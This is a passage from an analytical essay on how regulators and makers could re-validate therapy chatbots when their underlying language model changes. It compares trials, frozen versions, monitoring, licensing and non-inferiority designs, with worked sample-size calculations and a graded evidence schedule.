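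Unpacked is still an important case because Limbic designed it so that the underlying model could be changed. Software around that model checks each message for risk, works out what the patient needs, writes detailed instructions for the model, and checks its reply before the patient hears it. Part of this software runs on fine-tuned Llama 3 models, whose weights Limbic can keep when it replaces the model that holds the conversation.

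Limbic tested the design in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, which Giese describes. The researchers randomly assigned 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood or worry to one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or a language model inside Limbic's layer. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated the transcripts on an established scale of therapeutic skill. Sessions with the layer averaged 4.5, higher than sessions with the models alone (3.2) or with human therapists. The four models used, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, differed in quality on their own but differed less inside the layer.

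This is the most direct evidence so far that a maker can build a chatbot whose quality depends little on the underlying model. Giese suggests that such results could support a PCCP covering model changes. But the groups for each model must have been small. If a third of the volunteers used the layered version and were split equally among the four models, each model had about 19 sessions. With a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for a difference between two models would extend about 0.6 points either way, nearly half the gain from the layer. The ratings also covered only single sessions with volunteers who reported no risk of self-harm, so they can't show whether patients would recover equally well with all four models over a full course of treatment.

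The layer's detector for messages about suicide or abuse had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of risky messages a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss about three in ten risky messages. The exclusions and the supervising clinicians reduce the danger in the pilot. A later version for unsupervised patients would lose that protection, even with the same model and layer.

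### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union governments designate notified bodies, usually private companies, to check all but the lowest-risk medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker of a certified device must get approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. Devices certified under the older law may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, but only if their design and purpose do not change significantly. European guidance treats a changed algorithm as a significant change, but not a simple bug fix. A company that added a language model to an old scripted chatbot would therefore probably lose this extra time and need a new certificate.

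The EU's AI Act classes medical software as high-risk if it uses AI and needs a notified body's assessment. A "substantial modification" to such software requires a new assessment. The term covers any change to the purpose for which the system was assessed, and any change that affects compliance with the Act and that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count, which resembles a PCCP. Replacing the supplier's model is a different kind of change, so its treatment would depend on how well the first assessment had provided for it. These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules, until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

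The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also favours planned changes, and in 2023 it published principles for predetermined change control plans jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles call for plans that are limited to specific changes, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and maintained throughout the product's life. They are not law, and Britain's device regulations still derive from older European rules, under which makers of some low-risk software certify it themselves. These makers could replace a model without an outside body first reviewing the evidence. Stronger duties to monitor devices and report serious incidents took effect in June 2025, so British regulators may learn of a harmful update mainly from its effects on patients.

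### Chatbots sold as wellness products

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health use one that falls outside these rules. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease, and the FDA does not enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. The FDA states in its briefing that most mental-health apps on sale are consumer wellness apps that it has neither reviewed nor authorised. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT usually fall outside the rules too, because whether software is a medical device depends on the use its maker intends. The maker's stated purpose is also central in the EU and the UK.

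If Tern's company says on its website that Tern treats depression, Tern is a device, and replacing its model raises all the questions above. If the company instead says that Tern helps people manage everyday stress, it may be able to replace the model every week without telling any medical regulator, even though the model, the exercises and many of the users could be the same.

Ash is an example of how narrow the distinction can be. According to the FDA's minutes of the November 2025 meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI presented it as a wellness app for stress and relationship difficulties, and argued that such products can remain low-risk under existing guidance. But the average participant in the company's own study of Ash began with moderately severe depression. Hull told the committee that Ash repeatedly informs users it cannot diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional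 care. Zuckerman objected that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

The distinction also gives makers a reason to avoid medical claims. A company that seeks authorisation for a depression treatment has to produce evidence and then justify later changes. A competitor that makes only wellness claims can skip the trial, or it can run one, publish the result and replace the model the next day. Users could still find the published result, and no medical regulator would have to decide whether it applied to the chatbot they were using.

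## What re-validation to require: the proposals compared

When a chatbot's model changes, proposals differ on what its maker must show before it can keep citing the old trial. They range from a full new trial to a rerun of automated tests. They also differ on who should do the work and what counts as evidence.

### A new trial for every material change

The strictest rule would require a new randomised trial after any change that could affect patients' benefit or risk. Areán asked for something close to this at the FDA's advisory meeting, for when a new therapeutic strategy emerges. The advantage is that a trial measures recovery directly, whereas nobody has yet shown that a benchmark can predict it.

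An article in Behavioral Health Tech, written from within the company ieso, calls repeating a safety trial at every model update "unsustainable". It argues that companies stop improving a product once they have tested it, because any update might invalidate the result. ieso makes Velora, a digital programme for anxiety and depression, so it would gain from a lighter rule. The article still describes trials as essential for finding out which parts of a treatment work.

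One of its examples is Pear Therapeutics, the maker of reSET, which staked its business on FDA authorisation and went bankrupt. But according to the article, Pear failed because adoption lagged and insurers did not pay. Its failure is a reason to doubt that authorisation guarantees a market, but it is little evidence on whether trials cost too much.

A company might need fewer trials if it tested several models at once. Facchini distinguishes properties of one model from properties shared by a whole class of models, and recommends auditing the class. Tern's maker could randomise patients among a waiting list and three versions of Tern, each using a model from a different supplier. If all three versions helped by similar amounts, the maker would have some reason to expect the same of a fourth. If one did much worse, the maker would know that it couldn't assume a new model was as good as the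 old one. Three models are a small sample, though, and the trial would need more patients than a trial of one.

### A frozen version

A company can avoid the problem by not changing its product. A strict rule would let it claim a benefit only while it runs the version that produced the benefit, so no one would have to guess how a new model affects patients.

Dartmouth could do this with Therabot because it can keep the weights of the models it tested, which a company that rents its model usually can't do. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, suppliers had retired two of them, the third was no longer available through the route Facchini had used, and the fourth behaved differently under the same name.

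The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a lobbying group, has argued that "locked" AI models, which don't change on their own, may carry less risk and may not need monitoring after release. Its argument was among more than 100 comments on an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices, according to MedTech Dive. The argument is reasonable for a model on the maker's own servers. But a rented model that the chatbot's maker considers locked can still change when the supplier alters a filter. Even a fully locked chatbot can have users unlike those in its trial.

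Freezing also preserves faults, because correcting one creates a new version. A strict freeze would therefore either forbid the repair or end the claim.

A milder rule would require a health claim to state which version of the chatbot was tested. Tern's website could say that an earlier version reduced depression by three points more than waiting, and that nobody has measured the effect of the current one. This would cost almost nothing. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, made a similar request to the FDA, asking that patients be told when a model is updated. The rule would make the claim honest, but a person looking for help would still not know whether the current version works.

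### Re-benchmarking with monitoring

ieso's description of how it updates Velora is a fair picture of what re-benchmarking with monitoring would involve. Before each release, artificial patients talk with the new version, which has to meet thresholds for safety, quality and fidelity to the therapy. After release, software watches the conversations and clinicians review the replies it flags. Users fill in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire inside the product.

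This process is fast enough to keep up with suppliers' model changes. It also covers every user, so it can reveal faults too rare to appear in a trial. ieso says its updates are always reversible, but with a rented model that would be true only until the supplier shut down the old version.

The pass marks are a weak point. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), an article on an FDA law blog, notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain how makers should set the design requirements that determine the pass marks. For Tern, nobody knows whether a score of 85% or 95% with simulated patients would preserve the three-point benefit. Without a control group, questionnaires from users can't show whether the benefit remains.

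The ieso article goes further and proposes that regulators approve companies with good practices instead of fixed products. One reason for caution about this approach is the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI released to everyone despite its many checks.

### Less evidence before release, more after it

If the FDA accepts more uncertainty at authorisation in return for what Arnold & Porter calls "robust postmarket monitoring", developers will need less evidence for a chatbot before patients use it.

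Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, argues that paying for evidence before release can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Gathering the evidence after release would save companies money and, in its view, give the FDA more of it. Innolitics also says that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the FDA would be giving up trial evidence in return for monitoring that would largely happen anyway. The exchange makes more sense if it leads makers to monitor who otherwise wouldn't, or requires makers to report what they find.

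Lenz doubts that the FDA will agree to it. Earlier guidance from the agency's device centre allowed data collected after release to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the centre has been reluctant to use this option. Lenz adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. If the FDA relaxed its requirements first and never got those powers, patients would bear the extra uncertainty without the monitoring that was supposed to justify it.

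Much of the device industry has also opposed compulsory monitoring. In the earlier round of comments, the trade group AdvaMed said that existing quality rules were enough and that duplicate requirements could harm patients and innovation. The American Hospital Association wanted more monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it, since some rural hospitals lack the staff. The American College of Surgeons took a similar position. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that care providers repeated the argument in their comments on the new paper, saying developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

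These positions follow the groups' interests fairly closely. Manufacturers want fewer obligations, and hospitals want the obligations to fall on manufacturers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, hospitals and suppliers of foundation models, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access and discourage investment. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University with no product to sell, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

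Monitoring may well find a dangerous reply sooner than a trial would, but it can replace a trial's evidence about recovery only if the maker randomly assigns some users to a different version or to a control.

### Licensing chatbots like clinicians

Nobody can test in advance every decision a doctor will make, so doctors pass exams, practise under supervision and then receive a licence that a board can take away. In the journal *JAMA* in April 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a similar system for autonomous clinical AI.

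Bergman explained the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of an AI system in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a one- or two-year licence for defined tasks in that setting, such as taking histories but not prescribing alone. A new federal office, funded by fees from developers, would run the licensing scheme, and each clinic would still have to check results among its own patients.

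An earlier proposal by Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra describes in more detail what happens after licensing. According to a Penn LDI summary, the AI would retake updated benchmarks every year. Boards could put it on probation, demand repairs or suspend its licence, and would keep a public list of disciplined models. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for systems with restricted licences, while developers would become liable as the systems gained autonomy.

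In *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (2025), Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues make a related case for moving beyond rules written for static devices. One of their long-term options, according to the summary in Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents*, is to grant an agent autonomy only after it has performed safely and effectively. They think regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules, take too many resources for widespread use. Their university, TU Dresden (2025), adds that regulators, health-care providers and developers would have to work together.

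For a changing chatbot, the supervised period is the most useful part of these plans because it tests the whole product with patients. Bergman similarly argues that US government reviews of powerful models examine only the model, while the clinical risk arises where somebody deploys it. The exam is less useful because models' scores on such questions poorly predicted their users' results in the British trial with invented cases.

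The comparison with doctors also fails when the model changes. A doctor who renews a licence is the same person who passed the exam, but a chatbot with a new underlying model is more like a different doctor using a predecessor's licence. If the board retests once a year and model changes are equally likely at any time, a new model will treat patients for six months on average before its first retest. Facchini therefore recommends requiring new audits when the model changes rather than on fixed dates. A licence that lapsed whenever the model changed would stop a new model from treating patients before it was retested, but the board would still have to decide how much evidence to require for renewal.

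Rittenberg (2025) considers licensing more flexible than current regulation but notes that somebody would still have to assess a model's potential for harm before release, that responsibility for errors is unsettled, and that it is unclear whether boards could acquire the expertise. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US think tank, would require the board to make a final decision on a licence within 90 days of a complete application. Any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market would need a two-thirds vote. If that requirement covered a rule suspending licences after a model change, five votes on a nine-member board would not be enough to pass it.

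### A worked non-inferiority trial

Tern's maker needs to show only that a new version isn't much worse than the old one, not that it is better. A non-inferiority trial tests this by randomising patients between the two versions and checking whether the new one could be worse by more than a stated amount, called the margin.

The Therabot trial can supply a margin. After four weeks, depression scores had improved by 3.5 points more with Therabot than on the waiting list. A new version that lost less than half of that, or 1.75 points, would keep more than half of the original benefit, assuming the old version still helped as much as it did in the trial.

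Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. The researchers accept a 2.5% chance of passing a version that really is 1.75 points worse, and want a 90% chance of passing one that is just as good. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 1.282 in the standard formula:

people per group = 2 × 6² × (1.96 + 1.282)² / 1.75² = 247.1

The trial therefore needs 248 people per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, that means recruiting 310 per group, or 620 in all, about three times as many as in the Therabot trial. Participant payments alone would come to $124,000 over four weeks at $50 a week each, the rate Graupensperger and colleagues paid.

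With 248 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.06 points on either side of the observed difference. The new version passes if it does no more than 0.69 points worse in the trial, because the whole interval then stays below 1.75 points. A version that is really half a point worse would pass about 64% of the time.

#### Why the margin may have to be smaller

The 3.5-point difference is an estimate. If it came from 70 people per group, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5 to 5.5 points. If the true benefit was only 1.5 points, a new version could lose 1.7 points, which is within the 1.75-point margin, and be slightly worse than no treatment.

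To guard against this, researchers often base the margin on the lower end of the interval. Here the margin would be half of 1.5, or 0.75. Because the formula squares the margin, the trial would then need about 1,345 people per group, more than five times as many. A small original trial therefore increases the number of people needed for every later comparison.

#### What the comparison can miss

A non-inferiority trial has no untreated group, so it can show that two versions work about equally well without showing that either works. If the insurer ran one among members who rarely open Tern, both versions would do little, and the new version would pass because its results were similar to the old one's. Researchers should therefore recruit people like those whom the old version helped and check that they use the product about as much as those people did.

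Small losses can also add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. Three successive versions that each lost half a point would have about a one in four chance of all passing, for a total loss of 1.5 of the original 3.5 points. Comparing every version with the first, as Mohr and colleagues advise, would prevent this, but only a maker that holds the weights can keep the first version running. Other makers would need to use a control group again from time to time.

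#### Whether the model lasts long enough

The maternal chatbot trial took about 14 months to enrol 400 people. At that rate, enrolling 620 would take almost 22 months, longer than the roughly 16-month life of OpenAI's August 2025 snapshot. If a trial of 620 people enrolled 100 a month, it would take about nine months, including one month for the last participants' treatment and two for analysis. It could finish within a model's life if it started soon after the model's release, but not within the six months' notice that OpenAI promises or the 60 days that Anthropic promises.

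### Randomising users at every update

A product with many users can recruit much faster. If 700 suitable new users a month agreed to take part, the maker could fill the trial in under a month and have four-week results in about two months. The maker could also build the trial into the product. Whenever a new version was ready, it would randomly assign each new user to the old or new version and ask everyone to complete the PHQ-9 at the start and after four weeks.

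A continuous trial would use A/B tests to measure symptoms instead of preferences. Mohr and colleagues' cumulative trial, which compares each successive version with a control group, is an older form of the idea.

The maker can start by giving the new version to a minority of users. If one user in ten receives it, the comparison above needs 137 people on the new version and about 1,235 on the old one. That total is nearly three times as large as with equal groups, but fewer people try an unproven version. The maker should also choose the analysis in advance. If it checked the results every week and stopped at the first favourable one, a bad version would have many chances to pass. Sequential methods avoid this by setting a stricter standard for each early check.

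A continuous trial is impossible after a silent update, because the old version is no longer available. The trial also depends on people answering the second questionnaire. If users whom the new version fails to help stop using it and don't reply, it will look better than it is, so the maker has to pursue answers from people who stopped using the product. Users would have to consent to the experiment, and for a medical device the rules on clinical research would normally apply. A small company may never have enough users. If Tern enrolled 50 people a month, recruitment alone would take more than a year.

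| Proposal | Cost | Delay | What it would miss | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trial for every material change | High each time | Usually many months | Rare harms; relapse after the trial ends | Patients, maker, and a supplier that keeps the tested model available |
| Frozen version | Low at first; rises as the model ages | None | Harm from faults it preserves; differences in new users | Supplier, unless the maker holds the weights |
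| Re-benchmarking with monitoring | Low to moderate | Days to weeks | Loss of benefit | Supplier, to give notice; clinicians, to read conversations |
| Licensing | High to set up; then fees and local checks | Months at first; little later, unless a model change ends the licence | Changes between renewals; loss of benefit if exams carry most of the weight | Legislators, boards, clinics and makers |
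| Randomising users at every update | Moderate once the system exists | About two months for a large product; over a year for a small one | Rare harms; whether either version still beats no treatment | Users, maker, and a supplier that keeps both models available |

### A graded schedule

No single proposal suits every change. Correcting a spelling mistake doesn't justify a 620-person trial, and rerunning automated tests isn't enough when the chatbot's nurse is removed. The schedule below combines the arguments so far and is not any regulator's policy. It applies to a product like Tern, whose maker claims it reduces depression and has one sound trial to support that claim.

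| Change | Evidence that suffices | What triggers the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Wording change | Repeated runs of the old and new versions on the same crisis and therapy conversations; a record in the maker's files | A serious new failure, or a shift in how the chatbot conducts therapy that exceeds ordinary variation |
| Model update | The same tests, clinicians' ratings without knowledge of the version, and a randomised release to some users that compares exercises completed and people lost | A clear fall in completion, a different mix of techniques, or no old version left for comparison |
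| Model replacement | All of the above, plus a non-inferiority trial that measures symptoms | Failure to meet the margin, or a second replacement since the last trial with a control group: run a new trial against a control |
| New population | Reweighting of the old trial, if it included enough such people and recorded what modifies the effect; then a check on use | Any important group missing from the trial, or much lower use than in the trial: run a randomised trial in that group |
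| Removal of human supervision | A randomised comparison with and without supervision, using a narrow margin, and a gradual release that starts with mild cases | More missed emergencies or a loss beyond the margin: restore supervision |

Whether an edit counts as a wording change depends on its effect, not its length. In the trial with Afghan women, instructions alone may have changed how participants felt a week later. Tern's maker should treat even a one-sentence edit as a model update if it stops the chatbot from pressing people to do exercises.

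Suppliers' version numbers are no better a guide. The name GPT-5.1 Instant suggests a modest revision of GPT-5, but the model did worse on some safety tests. A new model should count as an update only if it comes from the same line of models and repeated tests find no clear shift in the behaviours that the therapy relies on. Otherwise, or if the maker can't tell, it should count as a replacement.

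For an update, checking whether users complete their exercises is much cheaper than running a trial of symptoms. If 60% of users complete them with the old version, about 385 users per group give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. By the earlier mediator calculation, such a fall would cut the benefit from 2.4 points to 2.0. The maker would have a result as soon as users reached the end of the exercises. This check can't show that the exercises still help as much, so a replacement also needs data on symptoms.

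A maker with an urgent safety reason to replace a model should switch first and run the trial afterwards. Until the results are in, it should say that the evidence of benefit comes from an earlier version. A similar emergency arises when a supplier shuts down a model, though the maker has usually had notice. If the old model is no longer available, the trial has to compare the new version with a waiting list or, better, an active control.

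If its members include more 50-year-olds than Tern's trial did, the insurer could reweight the trial's results to match. It would need new trials for groups the trial left out, such as people with severe depression.

A trial of removing supervision needs a narrower margin than a trial of replacing the model. In the trials of internet therapy, guidance added 0.8 points on average. If an unsupervised Tern were 0.8 points worse, it would still have about a 42% chance of passing a trial with a margin of 1.75. With a margin of 0.75, it would almost always fail, but the trial would need the 1,345 people per group calculated above. Even a trial of that size is too small to rule out a rare serious harm, so staff should keep reviewing flagged conversations well after the nurse's regular calls end.

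When several things change at once, as in the insurer's plan, the maker should test the combination that patients will use. The insurer could keep the nurse for the first few months and randomise members to the new model with her calls, the new model without them, or a waiting list. That trial would show whether Tern helps these members and how much of the benefit depends on the nurse.

For a model replacement, the schedule works only if the old and new models remain available together for long enough. Suppliers' notice periods don't guarantee this because, as Facchini points out, suppliers can edit the documents that contain them. A maker that wants to claim a medical benefit therefore needs either a contract that guarantees an overlap at least as long as its trial or a model whose weights it can keep.
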